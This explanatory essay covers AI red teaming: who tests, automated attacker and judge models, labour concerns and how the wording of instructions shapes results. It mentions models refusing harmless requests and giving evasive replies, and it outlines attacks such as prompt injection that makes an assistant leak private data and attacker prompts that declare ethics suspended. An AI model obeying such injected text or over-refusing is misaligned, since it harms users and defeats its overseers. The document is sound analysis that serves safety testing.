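# Human and automated red teaming of AI: who does the testing, who decides, and what follows for managing risk

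## What AI red teaming is and who does it

AI red teaming means attacking an artificial intelligence system, with permission, to find its failures so that someone can deal with them. The people who do this, called red teamers, might try to make a chatbot insult a customer, give dangerous medical advice or reveal private data. The system under attack is called the target model, and the organisation that built it is the developer. Red teaming differs from a benchmark, in which every system gets the same questions, because a red teamer reads each reply and adjusts the next attempt to it.

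Official definitions are looser. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) applies the term to any structured exploration of a new system's risks, whether by people or AI. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, defined it as structured testing for flaws using adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. These flaws included discriminatory outputs and the risk of misuse, according to Carnegie Mellon University's (2024) summary of the order.

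### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" comes from military war games. In 1812 the Prussian army took up *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union.

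*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counts as a red team any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans and assumptions, including groups that play the enemy. The report describes a failed case from May 1942, when Japanese naval staff spent four days gaming the coming operation against Midway. The presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. When someone asked how the carrier force would respond to enemy carriers on its flank, the vague answer suggested that no plan existed. The game had exposed this weakness, but the men running it were free to ignore it. Nobody made a plan, and at Midway the force met enemy carriers on its flank.

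Computer security specialists adopted the method in the 1970s. A "tiger team" from the US Air Force and the research organisation MITRE attacked Multics, a shared computer system whose designers had made security a central goal. Van Vleck, in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, recalls the meeting at which the attackers handed him his own password on a slip of paper. The manufacturer changed the hardware of its next machine to close the hole the team had used, and programmers found many other security bugs. By the 1980s the US National Security Agency had red teams for classified systems. Red teams differ from real attackers in having permission, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems, WTOP (2026) reports. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) urges AI testers to adopt practices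 that security teams developed, such as imitating realistic adversaries and agreeing on formal rules of engagement.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise held until then. Majumdar and colleagues argue that part of the older practice was lost in this rapid spread, because most AI red teams attack a finished model, whereas earlier red teams also questioned whether the plan made sense before anyone built anything. That is a fair description of the field, though a team that can only test the finished product can still find many problems.

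### One exercise in six steps

A hypothetical furniture shop has a chatbot that answers questions about orders. The chatbot may explain the returns policy, but only staff may grant a refund, so it must never promise one. The shop wants to know whether customers can get the chatbot to promise a refund anyway.

The organiser starts with a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, what access they have, and what counts as success for them. For the shop, these are customers, some dishonest and some merely confused, who can only type into the public chat window. They succeed if the chatbot sends a reply that a reasonable customer would read as a commitment to pay. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why the threat model comes first by comparing the red team to people a bank hires to break into its vault. The bank gives them lockpicks and rope if it fears cat burglars,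 or personnel files if it fears someone who would talk an employee into opening the door. With the wrong equipment, the team may fail to get in, and the bank will think it is safer than it is.

The shop then tells its red teamers which version of the chatbot they will face, which topics matter most, what is off limits (the payment system, real customers' orders) and how to record each conversation. The version affects what they can find. OpenAI notes that testing an early model without its safeguards can uncover new risks but reveals little about gaps in the safeguards.

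Twenty red teamers then begin their attacks, holding ten conversations each. Some plead, some insist that an employee has already agreed, and some just ask muddled questions about a broken lamp.

To score the test, two employees read all 200 transcripts against the definition in the threat model. Suppose they find a promise in twelve. The attack success rate is then 6% of conversations. But if those twelve came from five of the twenty red teamers, it is also 25% of red teamers, so a rate means little without its unit. Suppose also that two distinct faults caused the twelve promises, and that the employees can reproduce both. The shop then has two findings, because a finding is a distinct failure that someone has checked and can reproduce.

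The fix might be to change the chatbot's standing instructions and add a filter that passes every refund request to a person. Someone needs the authority to order this work and pay for it.

Finally, the team retests the chatbot. It repeats each of the twelve conversations several times, because the same message can draw different replies, and then tries new ways to trigger the same two faults. It also asks ordinary questions about returns to check that the chatbot hasn't started refusing to discuss them at all. Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming is only for show unless problems are tracked, fixed and verified. OpenAI also turns vetted results into automated tests that it can run on later models.

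### Who the red teamers are

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) distinguish four groups of red teamers in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*. The groups differ in pay, required expertise and relationship to the organiser.

| Group | Pay | Expertise required | Relation to the organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired experts | Salary or fee | Specialist knowledge | Direct |
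| Outsourced contractors | Wages or fees from an outside firm | Whatever the contract specifies | Through the firm |
| Paid crowd workers | Usually a small sum per task | Usually none | Brief, through an online platform |
| Volunteers | None | Usually none, though some bring a good deal | For the length of an event |

OpenAI used the first group in early 2022, when it asked outside experts to test its image generator, DALL·E 2. The 2023 DEF CON exercise used volunteers. Working conditions vary widely between the groups, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes many red teamers' employment as precarious.

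"Expert" can mean someone who knows how to break systems or someone who knows the subject, such as a doctor testing a medical chatbot. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists the two separately in its catalogue of manual exercises. Domain experts appear in nine of the works in the catalogue, expert red teamers in four and crowd workers in two.

Crowd workers were prominent in early AI red teaming. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one unusually well-documented exercise, for which the AI developer Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Anthropic asked them to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a short list of example topics, but otherwise let them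 decide what to try. After each message, a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. One type was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies people prefer. Larger models of this type were harder to attack, as measured by an automated harmlessness score, while the other types showed no such trend. Models that drafted sixteen replies and offered only the two least harmful were hard to attack at every size, though the researchers suspected that evasive answers explained much of this.

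The exercise also showed some limits of using crowd workers. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Some filled in the same template repeatedly, which makes sense for workers paid by the task. Nobody tried to misuse the models' ability to write computer code. Some workers asked for help with weapons or drugs, but the researchers could not be sure they knew enough chemistry to judge the answers.

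Reviewers and attackers agreed only modestly on how successful an attack had been. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts and compared the ratings with the attackers' own. Agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49. The questions the researchers left to the field included "Who should red team and why?"

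### Models that attack models

Automated red teaming uses software to write the attacks and often to score the results. It usually runs as a loop. An attacker model writes a message, the target model answers, and a judge model, an AI model that stands in for a human scorer, rates the answer. The attacker model then uses the rating to try again. The furniture shop could run this loop overnight and have thousands of conversations by morning. It would still have to define a promise in writing, because the judge model needs the definition as much as a human scorer does. If the judge model wrongly rated "I'll look into your refund" as a promise, the ratings would steer the attacker model toward getting more replies like it.

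The AI developer DeepMind gave the first well-known demonstration, earlier in the same year as Anthropic's exercise. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted to catch the sort of oversight that had embarrassed Microsoft in 2016, when users provoked its chatbot Tay into posting racist tweets and the company took it down within 16 hours. They used DeepMind's language model Gopher to attack a chatbot that was also built on Gopher. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive language in conversation, judged the chatbot's replies.

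The researchers first had the attacker model generate 500,000 questions by continuing a list of questions to ask someone, with no feedback on which ones worked. The questions were mostly innocuous, yet 3.7% of them, or 18,444, drew an offensive reply. The researchers then showed the attacker model examples of questions that had worked, or trained it further on such questions. They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker model whenever the judge model rated a reply as offensive. They added a penalty for drifting from its original way of writing, which was meant to stop it from repeating one successful question.

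With a weak penalty, the trained attacker got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, over ten times the untrained attacker's rate. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", mostly in variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and most of its successes repeated the same discovery. A high success rate in an automated test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many distinct failures it represents.

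Perez and colleagues presented the method as a complement to manual testing. An attacker model inherits the biases of its training data, so it may seldom raise certain topics, and a judge model can miss whole kinds of harm. Perez and colleagues suggest using the failures that the method finds to fix the tested model, by blocking phrases that recur in harmful replies, removing offensive material from the training data if the model quotes it, adding an example of good behaviour to the model's instructions, or training the model to make the harmful reply less likely.

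Two years later, OpenAI reported that automated attackers still tended either to reuse known strategies or to produce new ones that did not work. To address this, it added a reward for attacks that differed from earlier ones and had a more capable model think up the goals. Much of the available software is simpler. CSET examined 23 red teaming resources, 18 of which could test a target model directly, and found that most of these tools send predetermined prompts through a fixed process. More than half used AI to score the replies, and none explicitly provided for human scoring.

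### What the organiser has to decide

An automated loop that runs overnight is cheap, but Zhang and colleagues use four terms that allow red teaming to be compared on more than price. Efficiency means more tests for less money and time. Proficiency is the skill and expertise that red teamers have and build through the work. Agency is their power to shape the testing and make decisions that matter. Adaptability is how well testing can fit a particular setting and change as threats change. Zhang and colleagues ask which of these automation should serve. The question is still open, and Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, built a workshop around the tension between scaling up red teaming and keeping human expertise and well-being at its centre.

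An organiser has three decisions to make. The first is which of the four groups and which software will do the testing, and in what combination. The second is who decides what the testing covers and what counts as a failure. At the furniture shop this could be the manager who bought the chatbot, the staff who deal with angry customers, or the red teamers themselves, and each would probably draw up a different threat model. The third is who acts on the results, with the power to order a repair, delay a release or switch the system off. The Defense Science Board treated this third decision as part of red teaming. It asked whom a red team reports to and what the organisation does with its findings, and it recommended support from senior management because a good red team will raise issues that many of its colleagues would rather not hear about.

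## Deciding whether automation should save labour or build skill

Suppose the furniture shop's overnight loop works well enough that the manager no longer needs twenty people to argue with a chatbot. The manager can send them all back to their usual jobs, or keep a few on and give them harder problems. In a short article, Zhang and colleagues argue for keeping people on. They pair each of the usual reasons for automating red teaming with a possible drawback.

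### Three reasons for automating, and the replies

Zhang and colleagues don't dispute that automated testing is cheaper and faster. They object to tools whose designers treat human time as something to minimise, because then nobody asks whether the same software could make red teamers more proficient. For example, software could sort training material by severity, so that recruits see the worst of it gradually, or turn one expert-written attack into many variants.

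Automation can also spare people from distressing material. Zhang and colleagues think concern for workers has narrowed the debate to fully manual or fully automated testing, and that full automation may remove the people who could have overseen the process. They would prefer to preserve workers' agency with software that reduces exposure but leaves the decision with the worker, for instance by making a realistic image look more like a drawing. But if software could find the same failures with nobody looking, an organiser would need a better reason than agency to keep showing people the material. The case for agency therefore depends on people noticing or judging things that software can't.

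The remaining reason is scale. A method that runs on many systems with little change has to rely on attack strategies fixed in advance, which Zhang and colleagues think makes it less adaptable. Misinformation and bias, for example, depend on a community's norms. They recommend automated generation for breadth, combined with human oversight of individual cases and human-designed tests for specific domains.

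The article reports no experiment. Zhang and colleagues observe that red teaming has no standard measure of success, and they take this as a reason to keep human judgement in it. The lack of a standard measure also makes it hard to show how much human judgement adds.

Zhang and colleagues call these choices "governance dilemmas" as well as technical and labour problems. They don't explain the phrase at length, but their reasoning seems to be that the priorities compete and someone has to choose between them. When a tool speeds up testing, someone still has to decide whether to use the savings for training, an earlier release or a smaller budget. Whoever decides also influences which risks are examined carefully and who can object. That would explain why the paper addresses policymakers as well as researchers and companies.

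### What happened in content moderation

Zhang and colleagues support their argument mainly by drawing a parallel with content moderation, the work of finding and removing harmful posts on social media. They say platforms hired moderators as harmful posts multiplied, decided the workforce cost too much, and turned to automation. Companies then expected moderators to keep up with a faster process without giving them more support. They say this contributed to high turnover and class-action lawsuits, but they give no figure or citation for the turnover, and say only that automation "potentially" contributed to the harsher treatment. They also say it remains unclear whether automation made moderation more effective.

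Much of the parallel comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study involving some of the same researchers. In the summer of 2023, the team surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red team AI systems, and interviewed 22 such workers. They later discussed their conclusions with 14 in workshops.

Many of these workers felt pressure to work long hours because employers measured their productivity by time worked or items reviewed. One said they would be less likely to attend even a useful career event because it would reduce their production hours. These accounts support the complaint about efficiency as a target more than the claim that automation caused the problems. A red teamer whose team was "always overbooked" blamed the number of new features awaiting review, and others pointed to a lack of staff and resources. Some workers welcomed automation because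 they would see less harmful material. One worker saw no route to promotion and expected to leave after learning a skill, which suggests why people might quit, but the interviews don't show that automation drove them out.

Zhang, Amores and colleagues had expected workers to fear replacement, but several were confident that software could not do the subtle parts of the job. That confidence now looks misplaced, at least for moderators. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Meta moved about half of its human moderation requests to language models in 2025 and planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Layoffs had already begun, especially among outside contractors. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), employees told The Guardian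 in November 2026 that some teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size.

The evidence on errors is less clear. Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and catch 10% more real violations. These figures come from internal tests, and Infobae found no account of how Meta ran them, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. Employees say that the systems misread context, especially outside English, and that each fault reaches more users because software works much faster than people.

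Both accounts could be true. If "13% fewer mistakes" means a lower error rate per decision, a 15% rise in the number of decisions would leave the total number of mistakes about the same. An average can also improve while results in a less common language get worse.

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) puts the 2026 figure at 657, but Infobae's breakdown shows that this total includes other companies' platforms. These counts cover only the incidents that one group documented, and they don't show that every removal was a mistake or that AI made the decision.

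Meta's stated policy looks much like the hybrid that Zhang and colleagues recommend. When Meta (2026) announced the new tools in March, it promised to detect severe violations better and wrongly remove less content. Meta also said that AI would take over only after consistently outperforming current methods, according to a quotation in Social Media Today. People will still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the hardest decisions. Yet employees describe "skeleton teams". An organisation can call its testing a hybrid and still have too few people to do the work assigned to humans.

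The Decoder adds that Meta's models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. A company that lets its reviewers go still benefits from what they knew at the time, but it will need a new source of judgements when slang changes or a new kind of abuse appears. This is probably the best support from moderation for the proficiency argument, and it doesn't depend on the turnover claim.

### How far red teaming resembles moderation

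Red teaming and content moderation overlap. Four of the nine red teamers in the *AURA* survey also moderated content and labelled data. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares the repeated exposure to disturbing material in both jobs, but notes that little research exists on how it affects red teamers. Companies also outsource both kinds of work. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, one interviewee described a "massive, third-party team" that a company had hired only to review content for compliance. The amount of exposure may differ, though. The nine red teamers in the *AURA* survey spent a median of 15 hours a week with disturbing material, whereas 61% of all respondents spent 30 to 40 hours.

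The parallel is weaker for the task itself. A moderator classifies a post that already exists, while a red teamer has to think of something that may make a system fail and then get it to fail that way. *When Testing AI Tests Us* treats this active part as the difference between the two jobs. An interviewee in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) called red teaming a hard exploration problem. Others in that study, with backgrounds in language processing, saw it as a form of classification, and part of it is. Once the furniture shop has its 200 transcripts, deciding which ones contain a promise is much like moderation.

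This difference makes some mistakes matter less in red teaming and others matter more. An automated moderator that wrongly removes a post harms a user, whereas an automated attacker that writes a useless attack only wastes a little of the organiser's computing time. Mistakes at scale are therefore a serious worry for moderation but a much smaller one for software that only writes attacks.

A harmful post that a moderator misses stays on the site, where users can see and report it, but if no one thinks to ask a shop's chatbot about a gift that arrived broken, the test leaves no sign of the omission. Meta can compare error rates because it can collect posts and decide the right answer for each, whereas no one can measure a red team against a complete list of a chatbot's possible failures, because no such list exists. Moderation is therefore a better guide to automated scoring than to automated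 attack, and its history can't show whether people or machines are better at finding a chatbot's failures.

### The case for automating by default

The case for automating the search for failures has become much stronger since Zhang and colleagues wrote. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduces an attacker model of that name, argues that human exercises have become a bottleneck because they take a long time to design and run, which limits how quickly a developer can find new failures and build safeguards. Human red teamers also produce too few attacks, with too little variety, to train a model to resist them.

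OpenAI trained GPT‑Red alongside a group of defender models. GPT‑Red earned a reward when it caused a real failure, such as a successful prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, to make the system follow them. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task. As they improved, GPT‑Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT‑5.6, one of its production models.

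No human team could fill GPT‑Red's role in this process, because the training needs a constant supply of new attacks on models that keep changing. Zhang and colleagues discuss red teaming mainly as a way to find risks, and their case for proficiency hardly covers using it to produce training data. A developer could therefore accept everything they say about skilled people and still need an automated attacker.

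OpenAI's experience also weakens the assumption that automated attackers only find attacks people already know. In 2024 OpenAI said that such attackers typically repeated themselves. By 2026, however, an early version of GPT‑Red had found a new class of prompt injection, and GPT‑Red itself later succeeded in far more scenarios than human red teamers in a direct comparison.

The argument is strongest where success is easy to define. Each of GPT‑Red's training environments came with a threat model that specified what GPT‑Red could control and what counted as a successful attack. Prompt injection usually has a clear result, such as whether the system sent a private file to the attacker. It is much harder to judge whether a reply demeans a religious minority, and an attacker model trained on a poor definition of success will get very good at finding the wrong failures. OpenAI intends to keep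 human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT‑Red.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, by three researchers at the IT company Infosys (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), recommends more broadly that organisations rely mainly on automated tools that run continuously, and reserve human experts for the most complex or novel attacks. They argue that manual testing is slow, expensive and inconsistent, and that a system needs testing again whenever it changes substantially. Modern systems also handle images, audio and video in many languages, and attacks may unfold over several messages. A shop that updates its chatbot every week would struggle to test it adequately with twenty volunteers in one afternoon.

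The review gives the recommendation less support than its title suggests. Srivastava and colleagues gathered 4,340 records from 2022 to 2025 across five databases, but left out the preprint server arXiv, where they say most of the relevant articles appear. Their search was also so broad that the query they print for one database would match any open-access computer science paper in English whose abstract contained the word "automated". Collections of handwritten digits and everyday photographs were among the datasets mentioned most often. The review shows that the literature is growing, but it doesn't pool results that compare people with machines, so the advice to automate by default rests on the researchers' reading of individual studies.

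Some of their own observations support the other side. They note that safety training and filters work best in English, and that automated attackers built on language models inherit the same bias. They conclude that more scale will not fix this. They also recommend periodic human checks on automated scoring for high-risk subjects and, citing Zhang and colleagues, combining automation with human oversight. The two sides agree that testing needs both people and machines, but disagree about which should do the ordinary work.

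Reserving experts for novel cases requires someone to recognise that a case is novel. An automated system may efficiently sort the failures it finds but give no sign of kinds it never looked for. Automation may also make it harder to train new experts. Red teamers in the *AURA* study described their methods as intuitive and developed over time, and beginners may have nothing to practise on if software takes all the routine cases.

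### One tool used in both ways

The same software can save labour in one setting and help people think in another. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that rewrites harmful requests, each in the manner of a persona, a short description of an imagined person. The persona might be an expert attacker or an ordinary user with a job, a family and opinions.

The automated version of the tool works without anyone writing or editing anything. Deng and colleagues started from up to 150 requests and attacked six target models. An existing automated method, without personas, succeeded in 15.3% of attempts on average. Adding expert personas invented by the software raised the rate to 22.3% and made the wording of the attacks slightly more varied. Invented personas of ordinary users produced the most varied wording but raised the rate only to 16.0%. An organiser who wants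 more successful attacks can therefore get them this way without hiring anyone.

The researchers then gave 11 industry practitioners an interactive version of the software. The practitioners wrote their own personas, read and edited the attacks it produced, and asked for suggestions when they got stuck. Those who made more edits tended to have more successes (correlation 0.79), while those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer (−0.68).

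Human effort may have made the attacks better, but every edit was also another attempt, so the people who edited most had more chances to succeed. Everyone also used the persona tool last, after practising with other methods. Deng and colleagues treat the correlations as hypotheses to test, which is sensible with 11 people, especially as the paper reports no successes for one of them in one passage and a successful attack by the same person in another.

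The practitioners' comments are more useful for judging whether the tool builds skill. Attacks that the software built from their own personas surprised all of them. After two rounds of suggestions, one began using a suggested framing in new attacks. Another applied the idea behind a suggestion to a different situation. These could be early signs of skill, but the study took about an hour per person, and nobody checked later whether the participants had become better at red teaming without the tool. Two practitioners saw the tool as a cheap substitute for human red teamers when none were available.

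Whether efficiency and proficiency conflict depends largely on how the organiser uses the hours that software saves. If the furniture shop's loop produces 5,000 conversations, reading them all at two minutes each would take 167 hours, so a judge model has to do most of the reading. If the shop looks only at the judge model's final percentage, it saves nearly all the labour, but its staff learn nothing about how customers extract promises. If two employees spend an afternoon reading the 100 conversations that were hardest for the judge model to score, and write new scenarios from what they notice, the shop gives up a little of the saving and gets a better test next time.

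For some tasks, saving labour and building skill don't conflict. After every update, the shop should repeat the twelve conversations that once produced a promise, and typing them in again doesn't make anyone a better red teamer. The two goals conflict most when a release date is close and the budget is fixed, because the hours that would teach a beginner something are the easiest to cut.

### Evidence that would change the answer

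A fair test of Zhang and colleagues' position would give two teams the same system and the same budget. One team would spend it on automated runs, the other on fewer runs and more skilled people. If the automated team found as many distinct failures, including those that depend on local knowledge, the case for proficiency over efficiency would be much weaker. The comparison would have to span several releases because the claim is about skill that builds up over time. Turnover records from companies that automated moderation would also help. If moderators left those companies no faster than they left companies that automated less, the historical parallel would lose one of its main parts.

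OpenAI's argument would be weaker if models trained on automated attacks resisted those attacks but failed against human red teamers as often as before. That would suggest the training had taught them to recognise one attacker's habits. Automation by default would look mistaken if users kept reporting failures that the automated tests had missed and that skilled people could find in a blind trial. It would also look mistaken if experts found serious failures as often in "routine" cases as in "novel" ones, because the arrangement depends on that sorting, which would then be worthless. The furniture shop could check its own sorting cheaply by asking an experienced employee to read fifty randomly chosen conversations that the judge model had passed.

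## Setting the scope and writing the instructions

Reading fifty conversations about refunds won't show whether the shop's chatbot tells a parent that a tall bookcase doesn't need to be fixed to the wall. Whoever wrote the threat model left that risk out, probably without noticing, before the first attack.

### Decisions to make before the first attack

Early organisers differed widely in these choices. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, five by developers and one at DEF CON, along with 104 research papers. One developer concentrated on national security, while others looked for anything harmful. Crowd workers and conference visitors spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two developers reported six or seven months of testing. All six exercises uncovered problems, and none led a developer to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues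 thought red teaming worthwhile, but warned that offering it as the answer to every safety concern came close to "security theater". They drew up questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise.

An early question in the bank is what the exercise is for. The shop's manager might want one example of a promised refund to show the software supplier, a survey of everything that could go wrong, or an estimate of the risk from one particular fault. These call for different tests, and a team told only to "test the chatbot" will have to guess which one the manager wants.

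The next step is the threat model, which CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* sets out as a table row listing the AI system, its permissions, who might misuse it, the weakness, the consequences and a possible defence. In one example, an office assistant can read and send email and see private company data, and an attacker uses prompt injection to make it send the data out. The furniture chatbot can't do any of this today. If the shop later connects it to customers' order records, the threat model will need a new row, and the old test results won't cover the new access.

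The organiser also has to choose which kinds of harm count. Feffer and colleagues separate harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, from harms that nearly everyone agrees a system should never cause, such as leaking private information. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with the disputed kind and 19 only with the agreed kind. Feffer and colleagues consider this a misuse of effort, partly because attempts to prevent disputed harms have made models refuse harmless requests. That seems too strong, since hate speech hurts its targets even when people disagree about how to define it. But a disputed harm needs a written definition, and someone has to defend that definition when a colleague objects.

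Testers should have similar access and time to a real attacker. A dishonest customer can come back every evening for a month, so one afternoon of testing may understate what that customer could achieve. Short sessions also narrow the scope of testing, even if the instructions are broad. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because the model produced it easily, while experts with more time chose other risks and explored them further.

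Finally, the bank includes questions about how much risk is acceptable, why the organiser prioritised one weakness over others, and who will make the repairs. It has no question about who approved the scope.

Later work has added detail to the question bank but has not made it a common standard. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) presents the scheme that Microsoft's red team uses to describe threats, and recommends attacking whole products instead of the model alone. Majumdar and colleagues add questions for the planning stage, such as whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. By late 2026, some published reports still mentioned red teaming without describing the red teamers' instructions.

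### How much the instructions change the result

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, released in November 2026, Feffer and a largely new group of researchers reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and identified thirteen features that varied among their instructions. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than five hundred words. Some never said what counted as harm, while others defined every category. Instructions for people usually open with an objective and often list forbidden actions. Those for AI attackers tend to open by assigning a role, and many tell the attacker that ethical limits don't apply to it. Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm can give their testers almost entirely different instructions.

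The researchers then ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They took five real sets, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each one to target harm to people's autonomy, bodies or minds. Each kind of harm was described at three levels of detail, for a total of 45 versions. For bodily harm, the broadest version mentioned only "physical harm", the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest focused on making a particular poison.

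The same attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each version. An existing automated method refined them and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Some replies failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812 valid results. A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate (share of valid attempts) |
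|---|---|
| Examples of harm | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail in naming the harm | 18.3% broad, 16.1% middle, 17.3% narrow |

Examples may help because they give the attacker a pattern to copy. The researchers suggest that definitions may have the opposite effect because a formal statement of the harm can trigger a refusal. Scoring depends on the definitions, so an organiser shouldn't drop them to get a higher success rate. Length was the strongest predictor of the four features. After the researchers adjusted for the other features, short instructions did better than long ones, and medium-length ones still did worst.

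The average success rates for each level of detail hide opposite patterns across types of harm. Narrower instructions lowered the success rate for harm to autonomy (from 19.2% to 15.3%) and for physical harm (from 14.6% to 12.5%). For psychological harm, the narrowest instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. An organiser therefore can't assume that more specific instructions will expose more failures. A model may be better defended against a notorious request than against a vague one in the same area.

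The researchers also found that the organiser's choice of harm affected the success of attacks nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical difference between kinds of harm, one standard deviation, multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical difference between target models. If 17% of attacks succeed to begin with, the first shift would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%.

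Both multipliers are rough because they come from three kinds of harm and five models. Together, the factors in the statistical analysis explained only about a tenth of the variation in results. The main experiment used one attacker model and one judge model, but the main patterns held when a leading proprietary model was the attacker or the target.

The evidence is stronger for the kind of harm and the level of detail, which the researchers assigned, than for length, examples and definitions, which they only observed. They can attribute differences in results to the features they assigned. But examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so the gap between 21.7% and 14.4% could reflect something else about the texts that contained examples. All the testers were software, so the experiment can't show whether people respond to wording in the same way.

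Even so, the study suggests that automation doesn't take people out of red teaming, because a person still chooses which harms the attacks are meant to cause, even when software writes every attack. The researchers conclude that coverage is largely a design decision. If a test finds few psychological harms, the model may be robust or the instructions may have directed the attacker to other harms, and a reader can't tell which without seeing the instructions. The researchers want organisers to disclose the instructions, or at least to describe them by the thirteen features when the exact text would help real attackers.

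### How organisations narrow the scope

A well-written scope can still shrink once work begins. Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 practitioners in China for *Organization Matters* and identified three ways employers and clients limited red teaming.

They use "organisational resistance" to mean an organisation's refusal to make the changes a finding calls for. One interviewee tested weather prediction software for an outside firm. The team got into the underlying system, paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data, and generated false reports of weather disasters. Leaders at first thought the reports might make good social media promotion. When they understood what the attack meant, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not repair it.

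"Organisational inertia" means that a red team finds little because its surroundings discourage a thorough search. A manager told an outside expert on a government project to use some imagination and avoid any strategy already documented online, because the engineers would have dealt with those. They may have, but a test that excluded those strategies could not confirm it. Another interviewee said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where those colleagues expect them.

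The researchers use "mediocracy" to mean doing just enough about safety to avoid punishment. An engineer at an online shopping company said it didn't want to be the least compliant firm in the industry, but would aim to be "the second least". The engineer thought that safer systems gave customers a worse experience, and that regulators were unlikely to single out a company that wasn't at the bottom. The same attitude can shape a test plan. At a social media company, each member of a four-person team watched for a separate list of forbidden keywords, and their meetings covered only those lists.

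Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited some participants through others, and more than half had under a year's experience. The reported timing does help explain the pressure, though. Eleven described testing that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then a fault in the basic design is expensive to fix, which gives managers a reason to keep the design out of scope.

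### What the public tested at DEF CON

The nonprofit organisers of the 2023 DEF CON exercise based its scope on public policy. They wrote 21 challenges and linked each one to principles in the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, such as privacy and protection from discrimination. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that eight companies supplied models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Contestants had 50 minutes each, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*.

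The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. The challenge to extract a hidden credit card number attracted 2,350 conversations. Only 275 were about false information on citizens' rights, and 191 about "overcorrection", where a model treats similar questions about majority and minority groups inconsistently. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that contestants succeeded in 40% of their submissions on overcorrection, so those failures weren't especially hard to demonstrate, though few people tried. The contest awarded points, and the three winners each received a graphics card worth $4,500, so some contestants may have preferred tasks that looked quick.

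The wording of the challenges narrowed the scope further. Five of them asked for false or defamatory information that someone could check against Wikipedia. This rule must have made judging easier, but it also excluded much of what a diverse crowd knows and a developer doesn't, such as how a particular town runs its polling stations.

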